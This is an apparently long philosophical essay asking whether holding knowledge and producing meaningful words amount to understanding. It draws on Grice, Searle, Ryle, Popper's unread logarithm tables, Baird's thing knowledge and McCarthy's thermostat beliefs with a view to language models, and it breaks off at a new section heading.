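# Knowledge and Language without Understanding: From Unread Books to Language Models

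## What knowledge, meaning and understanding are, and how the argument runs

A schoolbook may contain the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." The sentence is true, it has a definite meaning in English, and a reader can learn a fact from it, but the book understands nothing. Philosophers of mind and language have long used examples like this to ask what understanding is and what would count as evidence of it. The same questions now arise for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They write equally good sentences about boiling water, and people disagree about whether the programs understand what they write.

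The knowledge in the printed sentence, its meaning, its uses and a person's understanding of it are four different things that are easy to confuse. The page holds knowledge, because someone who has never left the coast can learn from it how water behaves at altitude. A sentence can have meaning without holding knowledge. "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain" has a meaning, but it is false and nobody can learn physics from it. People also use the printed sentence to do things. A mountain guide may offer it as an excuse to guests who complain of hard potatoes, and a pupil may write it down to pass an examination. The pupil may get full marks without understanding it, and so not realise that potatoes need longer to cook in a mountain hut.

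### Meaning and aboutness

The guide's words mean something about water, but she means that supper will be late. Word meaning is what an expression means in a language, and speaker meaning is what a particular person means by using it. The philosopher Paul Grice based his account of conversation on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The words mean only that the man has no conviction so far, but hearers will often take the speaker to imply that he has committed a crime and will be convicted. Grice also held that word meaning ultimately comes from human psychology. If he was right, a sentence can mean something even when nobody meant anything by that particular copy of it, because generations of speakers have meant things by its words.

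Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, a term that has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief about an iceberg, which has this property although the iceberg itself does not. Aboutness differs from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. A belief can be about phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, even though there is no phlogiston for the word to refer to.

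Dennett and Haugeland explain that ink marks spelling out a sentence about Napoleon are about him because people who know of him use those marks as a sentence of their language and want to communicate about him. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it that way. Original intentionality would be aboutness that a thing has by itself, and the usual candidates are thoughts. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. If somebody loaded it into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might feel that someone was replying. On the familiar view, which Dennett goes on to reject, the meaning of the answers would still come entirely from the people who made and use the device.

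To argue against it, Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines a drinks machine moved from the United States to Panama, where a local coin with the weight and size of an American quarter works it just as well. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that used to count as detecting a quarter now counts as detecting the Panamanian coin, because that is what its new owners want it for. Philosophers on both sides accept this about drinks machines. Dennett thinks that people are only more elaborate cases, whereas Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and others hold that there is always a further fact about what a person's thought really means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reviews another position, on which what something is about depends on its causes. On this view, a photograph of the computing pioneer Alan Turing is about Turing,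 even if a viewer takes it for a picture of someone else.

The dispute matters for machines because a critic who dismisses a machine's words as having only borrowed meaning must assume that somebody's meaning is not borrowed, whereas Dennett holds that everyone's is.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Take a rule that replaces "lower" with "higher" and "on a mountain" with "by the sea". It turns the schoolbook's sentence into "Water boils at a higher temperature by the sea", which is true, and a clerk who knew no English could apply it by the shapes of the words alone. But the same rule turns "Snow leopards live on a mountain" into a falsehood. Logicians who design artificial languages also keep syntax and semantics apart. They fix the symbols and rules first, supply an interpretation separately, and need a further proof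 that the rules lead only from truths to truths. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules, without knowing Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, and later put the principle behind this as a slogan, that syntax does not suffice for semantics. His critics object that a running computer is more than syntax because it is a physical thing with causes and effects in the world.

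### Knowing that, knowing how, and understanding

The pupil who gets full marks but cooks hard potatoes has one kind of knowledge and lacks another. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one too. Ryle borrowed a similar case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true",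 and the pupil accepts that too but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Adding more advice to a schoolbook doesn't solve the problem either, because the pupil must still know how to apply it.

Ryle also argued that even knowing a fact takes know-how. Suppose someone once found out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. When told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, and he cannot criticise other people's false estimates. Most of us would say that he no longer knows the distance. Ryle called being able only to recite a fact "museum-possession" and being able to use it "workshop-possession".

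Some philosophers reject the idea that know-how is separate from knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* contrasts their view with Ryle's. They hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, provided one grasps that way practically. Watching a swimmer while an instructor points is not enough. Carlotta Pavese, who holds this view, models practical grasp on computer programs, which break a task into steps that the system can carry out. Both camps agree that reciting the fact is not enough, but they disagree about how to classify what the reciter lacks. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks that much of this quarrel misreads Ryle. She argues that he used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms to attack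 the idea that acting intelligently means consulting truths, not to name two kinds of mental state. In her example, saying that a puppy knows how to sit on command and saying that it knows that it should are the same remark in ordinary English.

Understanding is the grasp of what words or facts amount to. People show it by drawing consequences, applying what they have read to new cases and correcting mistakes, as Ryle would have had to do with Nettlebed. A person can know separate facts, such as that it is raining, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding typically consists in seeing how things connect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Any competent speaker of English can therefore understand the sentence about mountains without understanding the fact, which also requires seeing that air pressure falls with height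 and that water boils more readily under less pressure. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of having understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have the feeling without the understanding.

Whether understanding also requires consciousness is disputed. Searle came to hold that understanding requires states that are at least potentially conscious, while some of his opponents allow that a program might create understanding without consciousness. For Searle, then, correct inferences and repaired mistakes are at best fallible signs of understanding. At the other extreme is the view that understanding consists of nothing more than these abilities. People who differ in this way can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

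### Two senses of "embodied"

"Embodied knowledge" can mean knowledge that an object holds in its structure, whether or not anyone grasps it. A clockmaker who sells egg timers to mountain huts might make them run a few minutes longer than timers for the coast, and their springs and gears then hold a fact about how water boils at altitude. The term can also mean knowledge that a creature gains through having a body. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one. One reply to Searle is that a computer with cameras, wheels and arms could learn about hamburgers as a child does.

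"Embodied knowledge" can mean knowledge built into an object's structure or knowledge gained through the body. The egg timer has the first kind, but it has never learned anything by seeing or touching. Machines can therefore be full of embodied knowledge without having anything like a cook's feel for hot water. It is safest to reserve the term for the first sense and to use "grounding" for the connection between words and things that comes through perception, action or causal history.

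### The argument

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. Some objects hold knowledge or carry meaningful words.
2. Those objects understand nothing.
3. So holding knowledge and producing meaningful words do not suffice for understanding.
4. So if holding knowledge and producing meaningful words are all the evidence that a machine understands, the evidence is not enough.

The schoolbook supports step 1, and Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, went further and counted as knowledge even tables of logarithms that nobody ever reads. Searle's discussion of everyday tools helps with step 2. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks we talk this way because tools extend our own purposes, and he denies that the door understands anything in the sense in which he understands English. He grants that understanding comes in degrees (he understands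 French better than German) and claims only that some cases clearly involve none. A printed page is surely one of these cases, though it may help a reader to understand, as a street map does.

Steps 1 to 3 have the form of a counterexample. Let F stand for holding knowledge and producing meaningful words, and U for understanding. To claim that F suffices for U is to claim that everything with F has U, and one thing that has F and lacks U refutes the claim:

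∃x (Fx ∧ ¬Ux), therefore ¬∀x (Fx → Ux).

This is valid, but the example must have all of F at once. A book holds knowledge and contains words but does not produce them. A strict counterexample has to produce sentences itself, as the computerised encyclopedia does when it looks up an answer.

Step 4 concerns evidence, and step 3 alone does not establish it. Smoke does not suffice for fire, because theatres have smoke machines, but it is still good evidence of fire wherever smoke machines are rare. The strength of evidence E depends on the ratio P(E | U) / P(E | ¬U), which compares how likely E is if the thing understands with how likely it is if the thing does not. A ratio near one gives almost no support either way. Among objects that people make to store or send out text, the ratio for holding knowledge and emitting sentences is about one, because libraries, printers and loudspeakers routinely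 do this without understanding anything. Step 4 therefore depends partly on how common such objects are. The ratio might be far higher for some other performance, such as an apt answer to a question that nobody has asked before, and a sceptic would need a separate argument for that case.

It does not follow that the machine lacks understanding. Humans also hold knowledge and produce meaningful words, and they understand what they say. Similarly, having four legs is not enough to make an animal a horse, but a four-legged animal may still be one. Searle draws a stronger conclusion, that programmed computers understand nothing. To reach it, he needs the further premise that such a computer has nothing beyond formal rules that a person could follow without understanding.

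One of the two main ways to resist the argument is to deny step 1 and hold that the knowledge is only in the reader. On this view, which Popper describes in order to reject, a book without a reader who understands it is just paper with black spots. The account of the Napoleon sentence as having only derived meaning does not support this view, because derived meaning is still meaning. To deny step 1, one has to say that whatever depends on users does not belong to the object at all. This principle removes the book as a counterexample, but it applies equally to anything a machine prints. It therefore does little to help someone who hopes to show that machines understand, unless they can also show that a machine's words mean something independently of its readers.

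The other way to reply is to accept the argument but deny that the machine meets the condition in step 4, because it does more than hold and emit text. Perhaps it can combine facts that nobody has combined for it, notice its errors, and answer the question about Nettlebed. In that case the argument is sound but doesn't apply to the machine, and we still have to decide how much evidence the extra performance provides. For present language models, this is much the stronger reply.

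We can therefore classify the cases, from a table of logarithms to a language model, by asking whether each one holds knowledge, whether its words have meaning, whether it can deal with questions nobody prepared it for, and whether it understands. The schoolbook holds knowledge, unless Popper's opponents are right, and its words have meaning, though only the derived kind. It understands nothing, and it cannot deal with questions nobody prepared it for. A reader who wants to know how long to boil potatoes at 3,000 metres will find the same sentence on the page as before.

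## A book of logarithms that nobody has read

Whoever wrote the schoolbook's sentence about mountains presumably understood it, and so did some of its readers. Karl Popper, a Vienna-born philosopher of science who taught in London, described a book that has neither an author nor readers. Before pocket calculators, people multiplied large numbers by looking up their logarithms in printed tables and adding them. Popper imagined a computer that calculates and prints such tables to fifty decimal places. Libraries receive the volumes, but they are too cumbersome to use. Years may pass before anybody opens one, and nobody may ever look at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure nevertheless contains knowledge.

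If he was right, this is knowledge that nobody has ever had. The programmers knew a method of calculation but not the fiftieth decimal of every logarithm, and the computer understood nothing.

### Three worlds

To make room for such knowledge, Popper distinguished three "worlds", though he asked his audience not to take the word too seriously. One contains physical objects, another states of mind, and the third the contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments and whatever is in books. A copy of *Hamlet* is a physical object, a reader's enjoyment of it is a state of mind, and the play itself belongs to the world of contents. Popper (1978) pointed out in *Three Worlds* that editions of the Bible can differ vastly as physical things and still be copies of one book.

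"Knowledge" then has two senses. In the subjective sense it is a state of mind or a disposition to behave in certain ways, as in "I know you are trying to provoke me". In the objective sense it consists of theories, problems and arguments themselves. Examiners use the objective sense when they certify a thesis as a contribution to knowledge, which it remains even if the candidate forgets it. Popper thought that science was concerned only with objective knowledge. He said that scientists often propose, test and build on their own conjectures without believing them.

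Most of Popper's opponents accepted that theories and books exist, but said that these were only expressions of people's mental states, or means of producing similar states in others. Popper answered with two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all our machines and tools, and everyone forgets what they had learned, including how to use them. The libraries survive, and so does our capacity to learn from them. Popper thought that, after much suffering, our world may get going again. In the second, the libraries are destroyed as well, so the capacity to learn from books is useless, and civilisation does not re-emerge for many millennia. The survivors' minds are in the same condition in both cases, so the libraries must contribute something that is not in anyone's mind.

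This is a good argument against saying that all knowledge is in people's heads. But it doesn't show that libraries are useful without readers, because Popper's survivors can still learn. If the libraries survived but nobody could ever learn to read again, people would be no better off than if the books had burned. Popper accepted something like this, since he held that theories and plans change the physical world only when a mind grasps them, and that the plans of a harbour have no value to people who cannot read them.

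### From a wasp's nest to a possible reader

Popper began his argument about the unread tables with animal nests. A wasp's nest is still a wasp's nest after the wasps have deserted it, and a bird's nest is a bird's nest even if no bird ever lived in it. Biologists can study a nest's materials and shape without having seen the builder. In the same way, he said, a book remains a book even if nobody reads it.

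But birds build nests for birds, whereas a computer printed the tables for people, so a better comparison is the nesting box in Popper's own garden. Somebody had given it to him, and for some years the birds did not seem to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it carefully and began to build, but soon gave up. The box was a human product, but it was also an opportunity for birds, and whether it was a good one did not depend on whether any bird used it. A box could be perfect even if a gardener took it down before any tit had looked inside.

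Popper concluded that what makes something a book is the possibility that someone will understand it, even if nobody ever does. In the same sense, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. He imagined that the human race dies out and that some civilised successors, perhaps visitors from space, find the logarithm tables and decipher them. No human had calculated or read the tables, but they were books all along. Popper held that for a book to belong to the world of objective knowledge, somebody must be able to decipher it in principle, but he conceded no further requirement.

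In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", Popper does not require an actual reader but still requires a possible one, which is a large admission given the lecture's title. Just as a nesting box is good only for birds of a certain size, a table of logarithms is a table only for beings who can count and compare marks.

### The entry for the number 2

The logarithm of 2 to base ten is the power of ten that equals 2. A table with five decimals rather than fifty has the entry

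log₁₀ 2 = 0.30103.

Taken literally this is false, because 10 to the power 0.30103 is about 2.00000002. By the convention of such tables, the entry means that the logarithm lies between 0.301025 and 0.301035. Two facts about whole numbers are enough to prove it:

2⁴⁸⁵ < 10¹⁴⁶, so log₁₀ 2 < 146/485 ≈ 0.3010309

2⁶⁸¹ > 10²⁰⁵, so log₁₀ 2 > 205/681 ≈ 0.3010279

Both bounds lie inside the interval, so the entry is true. The proof does not involve readers or printers. Popper thought that people invented the sequence of natural numbers but had to discover the primes and the difference between odd and even numbers. Similarly, the programmers chose the base and the number of decimals, but not the digits.

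Arithmetic alone doesn't determine what the printed digits refer to. Many printed tables leave out the decimal point, so the row for 2 may contain only "30103", which could also be a postcode. In a table of natural logarithms, which use the base e (about 2.718), the same digits would belong beside 1.351. Here they refer to the logarithm of 2 because the people who set up the machine used a notation that readers of such tables share. This is derived intentionality, since the digits get their meaning from a convention that covers every figure on the page, even though nobody ever meant this particular one.

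Popper chose a very favourable example, because tables of logarithms are unusually easy to decipher. Successors who knew none of our conventions might notice that the entries for 2 and 3 (0.30103 and 0.47712) add up to the entry for 6 (0.77815). They would find the same pattern for other products, give or take a unit in the last place. Logarithms to any base behave like this, but an entry of 1 beside 10 would reveal the base. If the successors misread a digit, the sums would stop working, so they would be finding out what the figures stand for and not just deciding it. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" contains no such pattern to help a reader who knows no English.

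If no reader were possible, the two inequalities would still hold and the ink would keep its shape. But suppose that the computer adds a random digit to every digit it prints, keeping only the last digit of each sum, and that the operators then burn the list of random digits. The row for 2 might now contain "58841", which is as compatible with 0.30103 as with any other five decimals, so nobody could ever recover the original. By Popper's condition the page no longer contains objective knowledge of the logarithm, although a correct calculation produced it. The scrambling changed no reader, but it removed the connection between the marks and the numbers that a reader would have used. So talking about a possible reader partly describes the page and the practices around it, just as talking about a possible blue tit partly describes the hole in the box.

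### Black marks and garages

Jean-Paul Sartre argued in *What Is Literature?* that a literary work exists only while someone is reading it, as a spinning top exists only in movement. The rest of the time there are only black marks on paper. His best argument is that readers supply much of what they find in a book. When Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, hates the magistrate who questions him, the hatred is the reader's own, lent to the character. Sartre also noted that someone could read all hundred thousand words of a book one by one without arriving at the meaning of the work.

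This is persuasive about novels but much less so about the entry for 2, since a reader who lends no feelings to 0.30103 misses nothing. She must know what a logarithm is, but that knowledge only gives her access to the entry's content and does not create it.

Heinz von Foerster, by contrast, argued in *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition* that libraries store books, tapes and other documents, which yield information only when a human mind looks at them. He worked at the University of Illinois among engineers building early computers, and he disliked hearing them talk of storing, retrieving and compressing information as if it were hamburger meat. He compared calling a library an "information storage and retrieval system" to calling a garage a "transportation storage and retrieval system".

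His real target was the idea that the brain works like such a library. If it did, a little demon with a mind of its own would have to rush about inside it reading the documents, and we would still not know how the demon understands them. He was right that storage does not explain understanding. Popper could agree, because he did not offer the unread tables as an explanation of how people come to know things.

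In a 1971 address, published as *Perception of the future and the future of perception* (1972), von Foerster went further and described knowledge as a process in a person's nervous system that nobody can pass on. He blamed the idea that knowledge can be passed on on a sixteenth-century Nuremberg broadsheet that shows a teacher pouring letters and numbers through a funnel into a student's head. He said that books are only vehicles for potential information.

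With the word "potential" he comes very close to Popper. A parked car is not a journey, but it can make one, so it differs from a cardboard box even when nobody has a key. The unread tables differ from the scrambled ones in the same way. Both men could agree that the volumes consist of ink and paper, that nobody is thinking about the figures, and that somebody could learn the logarithm of 2 from them. They would disagree about whether to call this knowledge, and Popper said it was "of no interest" whether he was entitled to the word.

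But the quarrel is about more than a word. Suppose two people look up the same entry, and one comes away with 0.30103 and the other with 0.31003. One of them has misread it, and they can find out which by looking again. This is hard to say if there is nothing but ink and separate processes in two nervous systems. Popper can say it easily, because he defines objective content as what a translator tries to preserve between languages, and both readers were trying to grasp that content. Von Foerster found it baffling that someone who sees the marks "ANN IS THE SISTER OF JOE" comes to know that Ann is the sister of Joe. It is baffling, but the puzzle would not arise unless the marks had a content that a reader could get right or wrong.

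### Is it more than content?

So the tables have content, but it is less clear that this content is knowledge. The philosopher Susan Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, a paper she wrote in 1980, distinguishes knowledge as a state, in which somebody knows something, from knowledge as a content, which is what they know. Popper's objective knowledge is plainly the content. He also allows it to be false, writing that almost every book contains objective knowledge, "true or false, useful or useless". By this standard a table with the misprint 0.30130 beside 2 contains objective knowledge too, although most people would say that the misprint, like the false sentence about boiling water, has a meaning but is not knowledge.

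The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible combination of letters. In *Objective Knowledge*, a review of Popper's book of that name, the mathematician Ulf Persson (2012) asks whether, if unread books hold knowledge because somebody could read them, all knowledge already exists.

It is hard to see why Popper's condition would not also count a correct table in the library of Babel as knowledge. Somewhere in the library, a table gives 0.30103 as the logarithm of 2. But other tables give each of the other 99,999 possible sets of five decimals, and nothing in the library marks the right one. A reader would have to work out the logarithm before she could choose the volume. The computer's tables are different because their digits depend on the calculation. The same program prints 0.47712 in the row for 3. A reader who trusts such a table will form true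 beliefs, and it won't be by luck.

This suggests an amendment. An unread text holds knowledge, and not just content, if somebody could decipher it and it was produced in a way that reliably makes such texts true. Popper would have objected, because he thought that no source of knowledge was particularly reliable and that science grows when people criticise guesses, whatever their source. But without some such condition, his "objective knowledge" means only content, and the volumes in Babel qualify as much as the volumes of logarithms do.

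Popper argued that special relativity has consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905, and perhaps some that nobody will ever think of, so a theory is not simply a part of what went on in Einstein's head. This seems to me his best argument, and it suits the tables well. But he also suggested that we may take the content of a theory to be the set of all its logical consequences. Every figure in the fifty-decimal tables follows from the definition of a logarithm and ordinary arithmetic. On this view, a single page with the definition and the rules of arithmetic would have the same content as the whole set of volumes, and the computer would have added nothing. Yet the tables are valuable to a navigator who needs a logarithm in a hurry, because the work is already done. This matters only to readers with limited time, so here too the value of the tables depends on a possible reader.

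Haack's own complaint is that Popper left people out of the theory of knowledge. Popper wanted to explain how we make mistakes and learn from one another, but people do these things and theories do not. A misprint in an unread table will stay there until somebody checks it. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes a similar objection, that knowledge grows only through critics and that Popper's independent world of contents undermines their importance. I think this is right about the growth of knowledge, but it does not count against saying that an unread table holds knowledge.

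Haack also argues that the world of contents cannot be both a human creation and independent of us. This seems too strong. Whoever invented the rules of chess did not decide that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, and nobody can change that fact without changing the game.

### What a text cannot do

Long before there were printed tables, Plato described what they lack. In the *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented writing. King Thamus warned him that it would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, and Socrates replies that people long ago were content to listen to an oak or a rock, as long as it spoke the truth.

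Popper might have enjoyed this reply. If all we want is the logarithm of 2, it does not matter whether the source has a mind. But Socrates goes on to compare writing to painting. Painted figures look alive, but they are silent if anyone asks them a question. You might likewise think that written words "spoke as if they had intelligence", but however you question them, you get the same words again. They reach readers who understand them and readers who don't, and when someone attacks them, they need their "father", the author, to defend them. Socrates contrasts them with the living speech of a person who knows, which he says can defend itself.

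A reader might want to know whether the last digit of the entry for 2 is exact or rounded up. It is rounded up, from 0.3010299957, but the page shows only five decimals, so the reader can't tell. The makers could add a footnote about rounding, but if someone didn't understand it, they would have to add another, like the teacher who kept giving Ryle's chess player new maxims.

A mathematics teacher can do better than the book. If a pupil suggests that the logarithm of 2 is 0.29, she can point out that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is more than 10³, so the logarithm must be more than 0.3. If the pupil has never heard of powers, she can explain those first. Her answers depend on what the pupil asks and what he failed to grasp in her last answer, and people usually take answers like these as a sign of understanding.

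Plato's complaint needs a small correction for tables, since a person who looks up 3 instead of 2 gets a different figure. But the reader picks the row, and the makers filled in every row beforehand. If a question has no row, the table has no answer for it.

Plato's complaint that a text cannot answer questions therefore distinguishes a text from a speaker, but it is not a complete test of understanding. A paralysed man may understand every word and be unable to reply. We deny that the book understands because nothing inside it could do what the teacher does, even in a way we couldn't observe. Something that does reply might still understand nothing. Language models answer follow-up questions, so the complaint does not apply to them as it stands.

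The unread tables hold knowledge if a reliable calculation produced them and somebody could decipher them. Their figures have meaning, but only derived meaning, and no one ever intended any individual figure. The tables have no understanding and cannot answer questions for which they have no row.

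## A refrigerator that keeps its temperature

A refrigerator keeps milk cold even if nobody in the house has ever wondered how it works, whereas a table of logarithms is useful only to people who consult it.

Suppose the owner sets the dial to 4 °C. A sensor in the cabinet changes its electrical resistance with temperature, and a circuit compares the reading with two limits, one degree above the setting and one degree below it. The machine then goes through a loop:

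1. The air warms to 5 °C, and the circuit switches the compressor on.
2. The compressor drives a fluid that boils at a low temperature round a closed loop of pipes. The fluid evaporates inside the cabinet, which takes up heat, and condenses at the back, which gives the heat off to the kitchen.
3. The air cools to 3 °C, and the circuit switches the compressor off.
4. Heat leaks in through the walls and the door until the air reaches 5 °C again.

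The circuit doesn't switch the compressor on or off while the air temperature is between the limits, so at 4 °C the compressor may be running or off, depending on which limit the air reached last. With a single limit at 4 °C, the compressor would keep starting and stopping and would soon wear out.

Suppose leaking heat warms the cabinet by 0.05 degrees a minute, and the compressor would cool it by 0.25 degrees a minute if there were no leak. While the compressor runs, the air cools by 0.2 degrees a minute, so it takes 10 minutes to get from 5 °C to 3 °C. The air then takes 40 minutes to warm back to 5 °C, so the compressor runs for a fifth of the time. If the leak doubles on a hot day, the compressor runs for 13 minutes and 20 seconds and is off for 20 minutes, so it runs for two fifths of the time. Nobody had to work out these times in advance, and no part of the circuit measures the weather.

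The loop fails in an unheated garage at 4 °C. The cabinet never warms to 5 °C, so the compressor never starts. If the same compressor cools a freezer compartment, the food there thaws. Someone who understands the loop can predict this without having seen it happen.

### Who or what knows how to cool milk?

The designers know between them how to keep milk cold, and their drawings record much of what they know. The owner may know only how to turn the dial. If the designers died and the drawings burned, a good engineer could still take a refrigerator apart and find out how to build another. She might not discover why the limits are two degrees apart and not three, but she would learn a great deal from the machine.

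The philosopher of science Davis Baird concluded from such cases that the machine itself bears knowledge. *Thing Knowledge* (Baird, 2002) argues that the things we make bear knowledge just as the words we speak do. Baird's example is Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling, who saw a demonstration of an electromagnet and then built a rotary electric motor, which he patented in 1837. It worked well enough to drive a printing press. Davenport had no equations, but he learned from one object and put what he had learned into another, and Baird counts the motor as his contribution to our knowledge of electromagnetism.

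Baird proposed that reliable function take the place of truth for devices, because a motor cannot be true in the way a sentence can. He finds a hint of this in mechanics' use of "true" for a wheel that spins without wobbling. In his account, we can use a scientific truth without knowing how anyone discovered it, and we can depend on it for our purposes now and in future. It also connects us with the world, which has priority when our wishes conflict with it. Baird says that these are ideals, which even theories seldom reach, and that a working device is meant to meet all of them. The owner of a refrigerator can rely on it for years without knowing its history, but cannot make a broken one work by wishing.

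He calls the knowledge in such devices "working knowledge". One of his examples is the direct reading spectrometer of the 1940s, which metal makers used to find out how much of each element was in a sample. Before then, an analyst photographed the light that the sample gave off and worked out the percentages from the lines on the film. In the spectrometer, light-sensitive tubes replaced the film, electronic circuits replaced the analyst's calculations, and the percentages appeared on a dial. The abstract of Baird's *Encapsulating knowledge* describes this as taking the skill out of the job by "skilling" the instrument. The people who used it to make metal may not have known how it sensed light.

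The instrument's designer did not fully understand it either. The output of each tube varied with the spot the light struck, and he did not know why. He put a ground quartz plate in front of the tube to spread the light, and the readings became steady. The aim was for the same light always to give the same reading. Baird describes this in terms of mathematical functions, which are sets of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs. For the refrigerator, the input has to include whether the compressor is already running, because at 4 °C a running compressor stays on and a stopped one stays off.

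### Knowledge without a believer, function without truth

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, and it seems absurd to say that a motor believes anything. Baird readily gives up the belief requirement, which he never thought essential, and follows Popper, who had already separated objective knowledge from anyone's state of mind. Pitt (2005), reviewing Baird's later book of the same title, raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He accepts that instruments matter to the theory of knowledge, but argues that it takes human beings to recognise a measurement as a measurement, and that an instrument's output becomes knowledge through what people do with it.

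This is plausible for the spectrometer, because a percentage on a dial informs nobody until somebody reads it. It doesn't seem to apply to the refrigerator, which works without being read. But cooling milk is not in itself knowledge, since a block of ice does it too. The refrigerator differs because people built its pipes and limits using what they had learned about moving heat, and because an engineer could recover that knowledge by studying it. So the argument that a refrigerator embodies knowledge still refers to a possible learner, as Popper's argument about the unread tables did.

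Critics can also object that function is not truth. A true sentence has a false denial and can serve as a premise in an argument. An oven that switches on at 179 °C and off at 181 °C does not contradict the refrigerator, and no conclusion follows from the two together. Baird claims only that function does the same jobs for us as truth, and his list of ideals supports this fairly well. But the list leaves out reasoning, which is a large part of what we want truths for.

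A machine can also work when its maker is wrong about why. In a case that Baird himself mentions, the physicist M. S. Livingston focused the beam of his cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, by adding metal shims to the magnet. The shims worked, but he wrongly thought they did so by repairing irregularities in a field that ought to have been uniform. If the cyclotron bore knowledge, it was knowledge of how to focus a beam, not Livingston's explanation. This makes thing knowledge look more like Ryle's knowing how than like knowing that something is so.

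Baird also draws on an older instrument, the pulse glass, which works by the same evaporation and condensation as a refrigerator. *Facts-Well-Put* (Baird and Nordmann 1994) tells its history. The glass is a sealed tube with a bulb at each end, containing some water or alcohol but no air. The warmth of a hand makes the liquid boil, and at that moment the bulb in the hand turns cold. Benjamin Franklin set one in a small draught at his window, watched it bubble day and night, and was puzzled that each bubble seemed to grow without using anything up. James Watt thought he could explain it, but physicists have since abandoned his theory. William Hyde Wollaston used a version of the glass to freeze water in one bulb by chilling the other, three feet away. The glass kept working while the explanations of it changed, and Franklin could use one without understanding it, so people can have working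 knowledge long before they have the theory.

The weakest point in Baird's account is his "thin" notion of function, which ignores purposes as far as possible. A faulty refrigerator that switches on at 12 °C and off at 10 °C produces ordered pairs as regular as those of a good one. We call it faulty only because people want their milk colder. Baird grants that functions have some connection with intentions, but he avoids analysing it. He sees that without purposes a spider's web might bear knowledge of catching insects, and the solar system knowledge of gravity. He says he would rather accept such oddities than take on the problems of intention, but he settles for requiring at least human craft, which a refrigerator easily satisfies.

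### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought such a machine could have beliefs as well. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers a thermostat that turns the heating off one degree above the chosen temperature and on one degree below it. He ascribes to the thermostat three beliefs ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is all right") and one goal, that the room should be all right. He admits he insists on this partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy.

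McCarthy distinguishes between whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and whether it is useful. An ascription is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but says that the simple case makes it easier to see what ascribing beliefs involves.

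McCarthy also gives conditions for ascribing beliefs properly. Let B(s, p) mean that we count the machine as believing the sentence p when it is in state s. A good choice of B makes the beliefs as consistent as possible, lets them change sensibly as observations come in, and explains the machine's behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. It also ascribes no more beliefs than necessary, so a stone that never does anything gets none. For our refrigerator, B gives "too warm" at 5 °C and above, "too cold" at 3 °C and below, and "OK" in between. A belief about the milk would explain nothing further, so we leave it out. McCarthy says that his thermostat has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. Nor does it understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language, not the thermostat.

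His home heating once gave him a practical example. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a valve had stuck. The owner of a refrigerator with warm milk and a silent compressor can reason in the same way. Either the circuit "believes" that the cabinet is cold, in which case the sensor is probably at fault, or it "believes" that the cabinet is too warm and the compressor is not responding. The owner can distinguish these two possibilities, which need different repairs, without a circuit diagram.

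So ascribing beliefs to the refrigerator passes McCarthy's test of usefulness, but its legitimacy is harder to judge. If a cook believes the milk is too warm, we expect her to smell it, move it to a colder shelf or warn a guest who is about to drink it. If the refrigerator "believes" it, we expect only that the compressor will start. The ascription conveys some of the same information in both cases, but McCarthy doesn't say how much has to be the same.

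### The hunk of metal on the wall

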